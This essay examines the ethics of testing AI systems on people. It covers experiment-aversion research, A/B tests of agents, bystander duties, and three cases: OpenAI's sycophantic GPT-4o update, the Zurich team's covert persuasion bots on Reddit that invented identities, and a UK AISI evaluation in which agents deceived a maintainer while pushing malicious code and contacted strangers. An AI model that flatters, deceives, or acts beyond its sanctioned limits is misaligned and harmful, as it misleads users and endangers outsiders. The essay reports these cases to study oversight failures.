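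The gap between objections to an experiment and objections to the policies it compared was usually smaller outside medicine, but it appeared for retirement plans, genetic testing and several other subjects. In a scenario about the design of self-driving cars, 28% of participants objected to the experiment, while 12% and 19% objected to the two policies. A scenario about basic income showed no clear difference. Doctors, nurses and other staff at a large health system reacted much as the public did.

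None of the stories mentioned consent. In the four studies whose written comments the researchers analysed, 18% of people who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told those affected, compared with fewer than 1% of people who read about a single policy imposed on everyone. Some participants assumed that experts already knew, or ought to know, what worked. People who assume this have little reason to see an untested policy as a gamble, and may see an experiment as a sign of incompetence.

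Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Critical Condition*, reached the opposite conclusion. In six studies, people judged either changes in company policy or experiments testing them. When people accepted all the policies, they accepted the experiment too, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and lack of consent. When they found a policy unacceptable, they also rejected the experiment that contained it, though less strongly than the policy itself.

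In *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, an interview with the Spanish business school Esade, Simonsohn says people accept an employer's experiment that pays some staff €5 for going to the gym but reject one that fines staff for staying away, because they dislike the fine. On this account, Facebook's mistake was to give people sadder feeds, and users would have objected even more if it had done so to everyone.

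### The dispute over averages

The two teams disagree partly about statistics. In the earlier example, a shopping agent asks the user before every purchase (version A) or only before purchases above $50 (version B). Four invented respondents rate version A, version B and an experiment comparing the two on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral.

| Respondent | Version A | Version B | Lower of the two | A/B test |
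|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Carla | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Dan | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose an A/B test compares an agent that makes surprise purchases, which Ana and Ben hate, with one that interrupts users, which Carla and Dan hate. Both versions get acceptable average ratings, although every respondent dislikes one of them. Each respondent objects to the test because it would give some users the version that respondent dislikes. Nobody rates the test below the version they like least, so there is no sign that anyone dislikes experiments themselves.

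In the 2019 studies by Meyer's team, each person rated only one option. If separate groups with the same tastes as these four had rated A, B and the test, the averages would have been 3.5, 3.5 and 2, and the researchers could easily have concluded that people dislike experiments. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that this explains much of the original result. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies, estimated how strongly each person's two ratings correlate, and used that estimate to pair up ratings from the original data. Across seven scenarios, the experiments averaged 3.48 and the lower-rated policy in each pair averaged 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. Meyer's team replied that this was an additional exercise with new data and did not correct an error in their analysis.

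The reanalysis left out the hospital checklist and blood-pressure drug scenarios, which showed some of the largest effects. Dietvorst and colleagues separately object that only people who read about the checklist experiment learn that the director has two ways of saving lives and withholds one from each patient. Similarly, only the drug experiment shows a doctor who is unsure how to treat patients and may be running an illegal trial. Participants may therefore have objected to what the description revealed about the decision-maker. However, when Meyer and colleagues excluded people who had complained about unequal treatment or preferred one of the checklist policies, the effect was still large.

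To address the statistical problem, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, had each of 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, the experiment's average rating was lower than that of each person's least-preferred policy. For the hospital checklist, for example, the experiment averaged 3.33 and the least-preferred policy 3.63. The exception was self-driving cars, where the experiment averaged 3.62 and the less popular policy 3.31.

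Overall, 24% of participants objected to the experiment while objecting to neither policy. Heck and colleagues compared that share with zero, but careless answers alone could raise it above zero, so the averages are firmer evidence. Across the scenarios, 44% of participants ranked the experiment as the worst of the three options, and 37% ranked it as the best. This design addresses only part of the criticism from Dietvorst and colleagues. Everyone now knew that both policies were available, but a doctor who runs an experiment still seems less sure of the answer than one who picks a drug.

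*Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (Vogt, Heck and colleagues) used the same method with 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the experiment below their least-preferred option, and 6% to 35% rated it above their favourite. On average, participants showed little or no aversion to trials of new Covid drugs and vaccines. This fits the idea that people object when they believe experts should already know the answer, since few people could have believed that about a new disease. The public may be similarly tolerant of tests of a new kind of AI agent, unless the company has said that the agent already works.

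### Does the effect hold up elsewhere?

Mažar, Elbæk and Mitkidis (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, tried to reproduce the effect in seven studies set in medicine. According to *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, a news release from Elbæk and Mitkidis's university, Aarhus, one study copied an original by Meyer's team exactly and got the same result. In the other six, the researchers changed the wording, offered more ways to respond and recruited people from several Western countries and other survey platforms. They did not find a general aversion in these six. The release also says that even changing the present tense to the past may affect how people see a decision.

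The release's claim to have refuted the earlier work goes too far. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) point out in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the exact replication succeeded. In the other studies, Mažar and colleagues changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered. Participants had to judge several hospitals on six measures each and may have stopped paying attention. Some of the measures did show experiment aversion.

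The studies suggest that, at least for some short medical scenarios, a sizeable minority of people, and sometimes more than half, object to an experiment more than to either policy it compares. The share depends on the subject and the wording. The claim that people dislike experiments in general is too strong, and so is Simonsohn's claim that experiment aversion is a myth. All the participants were judging decisions that affected other people, and they may react differently on learning that a company has tested something on them.

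### What popularity can and cannot show

Even a perfect survey could not settle whether it is right for a company to test users without asking them. A large majority may accept a test because its burdens fall on somebody else. People may also accept a policy because they wrongly assume that an expert has checked it, or reject a harmless experiment because the word "experiment" reminds them of Frankenstein. Mislavsky and colleagues find that people accept some experiments involving deception, which suggests that a company running such an experiment is unlikely to face a backlash, but the people it deceives may still have a legitimate complaint.

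Surveys are more useful as a warning. Simonsohn advises companies to ask users beforehand whether each version would be acceptable outside an experiment, and to drop any that would not be. This is cheap and would probably have stopped OkCupid from telling bad matches that they were good ones. The company would have to look beyond average ratings, because half the users may find a version unacceptable even if it averages 3.5, as in the table. It would also have to ask other people the agent affects, since plumbers would probably object to an agent that bluffs to get a discount, even if subscribers were happy with it.

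Users can challenge a full release more easily than a secret A/B test, which is a real reason to treat the two differently. When a company changes its product for everyone, users can compare notes and complain together, and journalists can write about the change. In a secret test, a user with the worse version may blame herself, and she can't know that other people got something better. This is a good argument for telling people about tests, at least afterwards. It is a weaker argument for getting consent to each test, and it doesn't justify releasing a product untested. Debriefing, which Meyer supports, would address much of this problem.

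Companies rarely debrief users after experiments, partly because managers fear the reaction. Simonsohn recalls that several companies stopped working with academics on experiments after the Facebook outcry. Members of Congress have proposed bills on behavioural experiments, but outcry alone may mainly lead companies to keep their results private.

### Where Meyer's argument works for AI agents

The argument works best for cases like the two versions of the shopping agent, where the company could reasonably release either one to everybody and the possible harm is an interruption or an unwanted purchase that the user can return. Suppose version B leads one user in 1,000 to make an unwanted purchase each month. If the company releases it to all 5 million subscribers without testing it, 5,000 people a month are affected, and the company may never connect their complaints to the change. If it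 first tries version B on 50,000 subscribers, about 50 people are affected, and a comparison with version A should reveal the problem. Asking for consent would limit the test to volunteers, who may be more careful or more forgiving than other users.

Meyer's condition about spoiling the result still matters here. The company could tell all subscribers that it compares versions of the agent, let them opt out, and announce the results later, without revealing which version anyone has. Her argument does not excuse keeping quiet just because a notice might put off a few customers.

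The case for testing without asking is much weaker when people face a risk only because of the test. A dating site that recommends bad matches as an experiment can't use the usual defence, that it might otherwise have done the same to everyone, because it has no reason to adopt such a policy. Without the experiment, those users would have received honest scores. Facebook's study is less clear-cut. It is hard to imagine the company permanently hiding most of people's cheerful posts, but its existing feed also filtered posts, with unknown effects, and the experiment could show whether that feed was harming people. Meyer told Nautilus that participants saw essentially what they would have seen anyway over a reasonable period. This is more plausible for a user who lost 10% of positive posts than for one who lost 90%.

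Testing an AI agent can create the same problem. If a company has its agent invent rival offers in half of all negotiations just to measure how much people concede, the agent makes those false claims only because of the test. If the company already plans to release an agent that invents rival offers, it would do better to drop that feature. As with Meyer's election example, showing that a test is better than an untested release does not show that the company should do either.

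The argument also depends on the company measuring whether people are better off. Companies often measure purchases, clicks or ratings instead, and a test can then lead them to choose a worse product with more confidence. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that test users had liked, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

Bystanders are in the weakest position. In the earlier example of the agent and the plumber, the trial may reach half a million outsiders in a month, while an immediate release to all subscribers could reach 50 million. Meyer's reasoning still holds in one respect, because a small trial exposes far fewer plumbers to a faulty agent. But plumbers are among the passers-by she excludes, since they gain nothing when the product improves and may even lose. Suppose the company compares a truthful agent with one that bluffs, and keeps whichever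 saves subscribers more money. If bluffing saves more, the company will keep the bluffing agent, whereas a manager going by instinct might well have chosen the truthful one. The company could include the plumbers' losses in the comparison, but it would still be deciding, without asking them, how much of their income to trade for its subscribers' savings.

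## What happened when AI systems were tested on people who had not been asked?

One argument for A/B tests is that they can reveal a harm before a company exposes everyone to it. In April 2025, OpenAI tested a ChatGPT update on a small group of users, saw encouraging results, released it to everyone and withdrew it within days. Those users had chosen to use ChatGPT, but in a covert experiment on Reddit and an evaluation by the UK's AISI, AI systems approached people who had not chosen to use them. Only the AISI evaluation involved agents working largely on their own. In all three cases, someone had considered the risks beforehand, but this did not prevent the problem.

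### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, April 2025

The update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, reported that besides flattering people, the model encouraged their doubts and anger and pushed some of them towards rash decisions. OpenAI found this especially worrying because many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

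OpenAI trains such a model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model towards the answers that score well. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the problem, since users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

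Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared questions without involving users. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged the behaviour, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

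OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test. They seemed to like the new version, judging by their ratings, which answer they preferred when they saw two side by side, and how they used the product. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

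The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of rating to help judge it. A model that has learned to please people at their own expense will get good ratings. To detect the harm, OpenAI would have needed to measure something else, such as how often the model agreed with users who were plainly wrong, or whether users still thought its advice was good a week later.

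OpenAI released an update that had good test results, even though a few testers had vague misgivings about it. It later called the decision "the wrong call". Those testers were the only people in the process who had noticed anything, but an objection to the model's personality was not formally a reason to stop a launch, so they had far less influence than an institutional review board would have.

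OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The one-day rollout left hardly any time to learn from the early users, and OpenAI only recognised the model's sycophancy on Sunday, after two days of monitoring feedback and internal signals. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

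OpenAI did not proactively announce the update because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. The post-mortem mentions no notice to the users in the A/B test. Afterwards, OpenAI restored the old model for everyone and published an unusually frank explanation, but it described no attempt to find people who had acted on the model's bad advice. Someone who quit a job or broke with a relative because the chatbot encouraged it may not be able to undo that, even with the old model restored.

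OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception and a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results looked good.
- It would add evaluations of sycophancy to the release process and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let users volunteer for an "alpha" test before a launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

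The alpha test is the only promised measure that involves asking people first, and OpenAI promised it only "in some cases". It might not have caught the flattery either, since volunteers may enjoy it as much as anyone else. Giving the uneasy testers more power to delay the launch would probably have helped more. But OpenAI itself decides whether to keep any of these promises.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit, 2024–2025

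r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply persuasive awards it a "delta". The forum bans undisclosed AI-generated comments. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers whose plan had gone through the University of Zurich's ethics committee broke that rule to find out how well AI could change people's minds.

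The researchers started with 34 accounts, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). Within two weeks, 21 had received shadow bans, which hide an account's posts from everyone else. The other 13 remained in use, and the moderators later counted about 1,700 comments in total. The researchers called this negligible on a forum with 7,000 posts a day, which is fair for the forum as a whole but less so for the people who got the replies.

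*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary of their results, describes how software randomly assigned each suitable new post to one of three treatments. In the first, the AI saw only the post. In the second, it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The software wrote 16 drafts for each post, and an AI judge picked the best in a knockout tournament. The account usually posted the winning draft after about 15 minutes.

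A member of the team also checked every comment for harmful or unethical content. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that one account still claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a Black man criticising Black Lives Matter, and a third an employee of a domestic violence shelter. A person had read and approved these comments, so nobody can blame out-of-control software for them.

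#### What the researchers found

The replies tailored to the poster won deltas 18% of the time, the untailored ones 17%, and those in the forum's own style 9%. Direct replies by human members won them about 3% of the time. That comparison somewhat favors the AI, because the human figure includes hasty replies while the AI posted only the best of 16 drafts. But the tailored replies also did better than about 98% of the forum's most successful debaters, so a weak comparison group doesn't fully explain the result.

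The profiling was one of the most intrusive parts of the study, and it achieved very little. Results for tailored and untailored replies differed by one percentage point, far less than the study's margin of error, so the researchers could have left out the profiling and reached nearly the same headline result.

The percentages also depend on which posts are counted. The summary, written while the experiment was still running, covers comments on 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded more than half because the posts had since disappeared, leaving 478. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8%. This lower figure probably includes many comments on deleted posts, whose authors may never have had a real chance to award a delta. Excluding those comments is defensible, but a reader who sees only "18%" would overestimate how often the accounts received a delta.

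The researchers justified the secrecy by the importance of the subject, so it matters how much their experiment could reveal about covert influence. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that it could reveal much. This later field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. People on r/ChangeMyView have asked for counter-arguments, so their situation is closer to the open conversation, even though they didn't know that an AI was replying. The Zurich results are therefore weak evidence about people who are not looking for a debate.

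#### What the ethics committee did

The researchers wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The university was more guarded about the committee's role. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the committee considered the plan in April 2024 alongside three related studies that did not use AI bots. It warned that the Reddit study would be "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules fully.

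They did neither. A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post that the committee's assessments are recommendations, not legally binding. The committee had identified the two main faults a year before the public did, but could not make anyone correct them. People often cite this case as a failure of ethics review, and it was one, but more because the committee lacked power than because it judged badly.

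It is also unclear who was responsible. The university told Swissinfo that the researchers were, because the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards. Yet Retraction Watch reported that the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation, partly because her office did not know whether to investigate the university or individuals. A forum member with a complaint would also have had trouble knowing whether to direct it at the university or the researchers.

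#### How users found out, and what happened next

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university replied that it had no power to block publication and that doing so would be disproportionate, because the project yielded important insights and risks such as trauma were "minimal". The moderators told the members on 26 April, 40 days after learning of the experiment.

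Whether the risk was minimal depends on what counts as harm. Few people are likely to suffer lasting distress from an online argument. But the information scientist Casey Fiesler objected that manipulating people through deception and without consent was not low risk, and that the forum's reaction was evidence of harm. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, asked whether members would still trust that they were arguing with people. A loss of trust would affect the whole forum, including members who never encountered one of the accounts, and a reviewer who considers only the risk to each poster will overlook it.

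Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told The Washington Post that the experiment had left him feeling violated. He had given up most other social media and joined the forum because it seemed like a safe place for human conversation. He also thought the researchers meant well and were right about the dangers of AI.

After the story became public, Reddit banned the accounts and worked with the moderators to remove the AI-generated comments, according to a statement by its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, in the Deccan Herald. Lee also announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologised. They decided "of their own accord" not to publish, the university told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). The ethics committee said it intended to review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. For the people who had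 argued with the accounts, the remedy was a public notice from the moderators, an apology and the removal of the comments.

#### Could the researchers have done it differently?

The researchers argued that telling the members would have spoiled the experiment and that real manipulators would not ask permission. An IRB would also consider the first point when deciding whether to waive consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst takes the stricter view that people who take part in a study are providing a service, so researchers must inform them of the risks, even low ones.

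Even if secrecy was necessary, the researchers could have tested AI-written arguments without inventing a rape survivor or profiling users. As the moderators pointed out, OpenAI had already tested how persuasive its models were by using a downloaded copy of posts from r/ChangeMyView, without experimenting on the members. The Zurich researchers would have lost some realism with this method, because it cannot show whether the original poster would have changed their mind. They could also have asked the moderators for permission, though the moderators said afterwards that they would have refused.

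#### What the released comments show

Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, June 2026) analysed 1,532 of them to see how the accounts had argued. The AI claimed some identity for itself in 43% of the comments, so personas were not confined to the few shocking examples quoted in early news reports. In 46%, it referred to an identity of the other person or of a group, such as their politics, religion or age. Two-thirds of the comments did at least one of these.

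These categories are broad. "I work in tech" counts as claiming an identity, though it is much less troubling than a false history of abuse. But 65% of the comments appealed to personal experience, which the software presumably had to invent. Three-quarters cited an outside authority such as a study or a law. Jaidka and Ahmed compared this with earlier research on human debaters in the same forum, most of whom made no claim to authority. They did not compare the comments with human replies in the same discussions, so some of the difference may reflect different topics.

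An AI model did the labelling. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of its decisions about identity and found no systematic errors. The archive does not show which treatment produced which comment, so nobody can tell whether the profiling led to more false identities. Jaidka and Ahmed also note that at least some of the accounts' instructions told the AI to disregard ethical considerations. That left the manual check of the comments as the main safeguard, and hundreds of invented identities passed it.

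### The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation, July 2026

The Zurich researchers intended to study the people they deceived, but AISI did not plan to involve any outsiders in its test. It wanted to measure how well AI models could hack into a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes how the agents came to act against some outsiders anyway.

AISI ran a challenge 122 times with seven models while comparing an existing simulated network with a new one. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test and were directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project and deceived people while doing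 so. One of the project's human maintainers refused the code. The agent also sent unsolicited messages and files to strangers.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. The maintainer still had to examine the code and deal with a correspondent who did not exist, much as the plumber in the earlier example spent time bargaining with software. AISI acknowledged that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, because avoiding it depended on people being careful rather than on any technical barrier.

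#### Why AISI did not prevent it

AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. Both choices were common in evaluations of this kind, and AISI made them to measure everything the models could do. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for weaker models, and admitted that it had not revisited this judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

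AISI also had no system built to monitor the agents as they worked. The activity began on 25 July, and on the morning of 28 July a general security system flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. An alarm built for the evaluation might have let them do this three days earlier.

The instructions had two further weaknesses. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary with models trained to behave well. In a number of runs, a mistake in the task description also made the task look impossible to the agent within the intended limits. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But this explains only part of what happened, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the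 task properly.

An ethics board modelled on an American IRB might never have seen the plan, since AISI was gathering information about models, not people. The maintainers were bystanders, and to identify them a reviewer would have had to ask whom the agents could reach, rather than whom the evaluators were studying.

#### What AISI told people and what it changed

The people targeted learned of the test only afterwards. Before publishing its report, AISI informed GitHub, which hosts the software project. The two organisations removed what the agents had left behind and notified the GitHub users the model had interacted with. AISI also contacted other affected parties. It published its findings, including its own mistakes, about a week after the alarm. The Reddit users did not learn of the test on them until nearly six weeks after the researchers contacted the moderators.

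AISI said it would no longer grant internet access by default, and staff would have to justify it each time. It was also introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during evaluations, and extra checks that tasks can be solved in the intended way. In future, it would assume that a capable model may try to exceed its limits, and would restrict in advance what the model could do. Unlike consent forms, these measures protect outsiders without anyone having to identify them.

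AISI cautioned that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions, in configurations that the public cannot buy, and that it could not estimate how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. It also could not be certain when an agent understood that it was dealing with real people rather than characters in a test. That uncertainty matters much less for judging the oversight than for judging the models, because the maintainer was a real person regardless of what the agent believed.

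AISI also planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. At the time of the August report, the two were still working out the review's scope. In October, AISI published an update on its security changes and a separate investigation of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. In the investigation, AISI wrote that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Anthropic also did its own analysis. But AISI ran the evaluation and Anthropic built the model, so neither can replace an outside reviewer.

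### How common are such failures?

The table sets out the same facts for each case.

| | GPT-4o update | Zurich experiment | AISI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To improve a chatbot | To measure how well AI persuades people | To measure how well agents can hack |
| People affected | ChatGPT users | Members of a Reddit forum | Software maintainers and other outsiders |
| Who knew beforehand | OpenAI | The researchers; the ethics committee knew the plan | AISI |
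| Review beforehand | Internal; testers' doubts did not stop the launch | University committee; its advice was not binding | Internal; based on a risk judgement made for weaker models |
| How the problem came to light | User feedback and internal signals, within days | The researchers told the moderators after the experiment ended | A general security alarm, after about three days |
| Action for those affected | Old version restored; public explanation | Comments removed; apology; results not published | Traces removed; people notified |

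All three cases became public largely because somebody chose to disclose them. OpenAI would have struggled to keep quiet about a fault in a product with 500 million weekly users, but the other two could easily have stayed secret. The Zurich researchers reported that no forum member had voiced a suspicion that an AI wrote the study's comments. If the researchers had wanted to sell the method instead of publishing a paper, they would have had no reason to tell the moderators. Publicised cases therefore leave out an unknown number of tests whose operators did not notice a problem or chose not to disclose the test.

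These three cases also leave out tests in which nothing went wrong, because those rarely make the news. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and most caused no scandal. It has not said how many A/B tests it ran in that time or how many users they included. Without such figures, the three bad cases could reflect a high failure rate or a very low one.

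Only the AISI case has a proper denominator. Ten of its 122 runs, or about 8%, included an unsanctioned action, but the rate varied widely between models. It was 21% for Mythos 5 (9 of 43 runs) and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (1 of 35). These rates apply only to one difficult task, which was sometimes wrongly described, with the filters off and the internet open. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents found and used material that others had left online.

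Other evaluators may have had better results. In August 2026, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and it promised a more detailed update. AISI was also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that had gone unnoticed. These audits are more informative than news reports because they include the uneventful runs, but they cover only the organisations that choose to do them and the harms that show up in their logs.

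## What can stand in for consent when those affected cannot be identified?

AISI could not have asked the software maintainers for consent, because it did not know that its agents would contact them. A company that lets an agent write to tradespeople has much the same difficulty. Mollen sets out the identification problem as an argument in four steps:

1. Researchers have ethical duties to the people their research involves.
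2. To fulfil some of these duties, they need to know who those people are.
3. In some research, they cannot find out.
4. In that research, they cannot fulfil those duties.

Mollen asks what would happen if companies tried to follow the norms of medical research, without assuming that they must. The answer depends on how much control they have over the setting. Facebook could have listed every user in its experiment, and Amazon knew who worked in the warehouse where it tested a robot. But Dutch police officers trying out body cameras could not list the people they would meet on the street, and Uber could not have known that Elaine Herzberg would cross the path of its test car, which killed her in 2018.

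An email agent falls somewhere in between. It has each plumber's address before it sends the first message and could ask for consent then, so the company is partly responsible if the plumbers aren't asked. Consent is much harder to get from the rival firm that loses the job, or from someone whose name comes up in a plumber's reply.

### The other duties that fail

Mollen shows that being unable to identify participants causes problems beyond consent, though most earlier writers considered only its effect on consent. Researchers cannot let a particular person withdraw, or delete that person's data. They cannot give vulnerable people extra protection, so an agent may haggle with someone who has dementia. They also cannot explain the study to participants afterwards.

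Compensation can become impossible too. Mollen's extreme example is France's nuclear tests in the Algerian Sahara around 1960. By the time France accepted responsibility and offered compensation in 2010, many victims had died or were hard to identify. Nomads had also made jewellery and kitchen utensils from contaminated scrap metal found at the sites, which spread the harm to people who had never been near a test.

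Even deciding beforehand whether a test is worth its risks requires some idea of who will bear them. Mollen takes two ways of weighing risks from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. One compares everyone's combined risks with everyone's combined benefits. The other requires each person's benefits to outweigh that person's risks. In the plumber example, the plumber's $80 loss and the subscriber's $80 saving cancel out when combined, but the plumber gains nothing, so the trial fails the individual test. The company cannot complete either calculation if it does not know about the firm that lost the job.

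### Does ordinary life excuse these tests?

Mollen concludes that such tests are morally impermissible unless there are overriding reasons. One reason may not be enough, because a company needs a separate reason for each duty it neglects. For example, the need for realistic results might excuse a company for not asking the plumber beforehand, but it does not excuse keeping quiet afterwards or refusing to repay the $80.

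A rule that always required consent would be unworkable. It would give every affected person a veto, however large the benefits to society, as van de Poel (2015) points out in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. People also impose risks on each other all the time without asking. Drivers do not get pedestrians' consent, and customers do not ask a plumber's permission to haggle. Moral philosophy has no settled account of when this is acceptable, and *Does benefit justify research with children?* notes that traditional theories do not easily answer this question.

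This reply works for an agent that haggles honestly and politely, since plumbers face that every day, but less well for one that bluffs. We accept the risks of driving partly because most people benefit from roads, drivers need licences and insurance, and an injured pedestrian can usually find out who is responsible. The plumber gets no benefit from the trial and does not know that a company is behind the emails. A company can also have 50,000 agents bluffing in the same month, whereas a customer who bluffs deceives one plumber at a time.

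### Research bystanders

Bioethicists have also written about bystanders in medical research. In *Beyond Human Subjects*, Kimmelman (2012) describes research ethics as a "refereed transaction" between a scientist and a volunteer, with a review board as referee. Their transaction can harm people who are not part of it. Kimmelman became interested in this problem through gene therapy, because volunteers can shed modified viruses and expose their families to them. He counts only harm that doing the research directly causes to identifiable people or groups, not harm from its findings.

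*Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), a workshop report from OHRP, the US office that oversees the Common Rule, describes a case similar to the plumber's. A professor wrote to 200 top restaurants, falsely claiming to have had severe food poisoning after eating there, to see how managers would respond. The professor could have listed the restaurants beforehand, but probably not the cooks and waiters whose jobs the letters put at risk.

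Few people in this literature deny that bystanders deserve some protection. The philosopher Daniel Hausman told the workshop that bystanders arguably have at least as strong a claim to it as research subjects, who receive information and can refuse. In one precedent, the US government paid reparations to the infected partners and children of the men in the Tuskegee study, according to *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), a recommendation from SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary.

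The main disagreement is over who should protect people who cannot be identified. *Bystanders and ethical review of research* (2020) warns that the number of bystanders could grow without limit and overwhelm review boards. Kimmelman would limit the boards' work to asking whether there is a risk to bystanders, whether another body already manages it, and, if not, whether the researchers' own plan is good enough. SACHRP would have boards consider only risks that are more than minimal, which partly accepts the argument from ordinary life. Hausman doubted that boards would protect bystanders well but could not name another institution to do it.

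Murphy and Weijer (2022), in *Research bystanders, justice, and the state*, argue instead that the state owes bystanders protection as a matter of justice. Their argument concerns publicly funded health research, so it does not directly cover a company's trial. Still, it suggests that a public body might have to protect the plumber even if no review board is involved.

### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

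Van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft, regards introducing any technology with little operating experience as an experiment on society. He derives sixteen conditions for an acceptable experiment from four principles of medical ethics.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits; someone monitors the experiment while respecting privacy; those in charge can and will change or stop it; they contain the risks, scale up deliberately, keep the set-up flexible and avoid weakening society's resilience |
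| Doing good | It is reasonable to expect social benefits; responsibilities are clear |
| Respecting autonomy | Subjects are informed; democratically legitimised bodies approve the experiment; subjects can influence it; subjects can withdraw |
| Justice | Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or benefit particularly; hazards and benefits are fairly shared; harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated |

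Van de Poel offers these as duties that stronger reasons can override, not as a checklist. Approval by a public body replaces each person's consent. A majority might then sacrifice a few people for the common good, so he relies on the right to withdraw, protection of the vulnerable, fair sharing and compensation to prevent this.

Mollen's argument undermines most of these duties. A company cannot compensate people it cannot find. The argument affects the conditions for avoiding harm much less, because a company can meet them with monitoring and limits like those AISI adopted, which do not require identifying anyone.

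### A gatekeeper's permission

In a cluster randomised trial, researchers assign whole groups, such as schools or villages, to different treatments. They often do this before they know who the members are, and members may be unable to avoid a treatment such as a local advertising campaign against smoking. Researchers therefore often ask a gatekeeper, such as a head teacher or village leader, for permission. *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials* (Gallo, Weijer and colleagues, 2012) found that only 69 of 300 published trials clearly identified a gatekeeper. In a survey of these trials' authors, 95% of the 181 who replied said a gatekeeper had been involved.

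Some gatekeepers have gone further and consented on other people's behalf. In a Canadian trial of a school exercise programme, teachers accepted the programme for their pupils whether or not the parents had agreed to have their children evaluated, but the researchers left out data on children whose parents refused.

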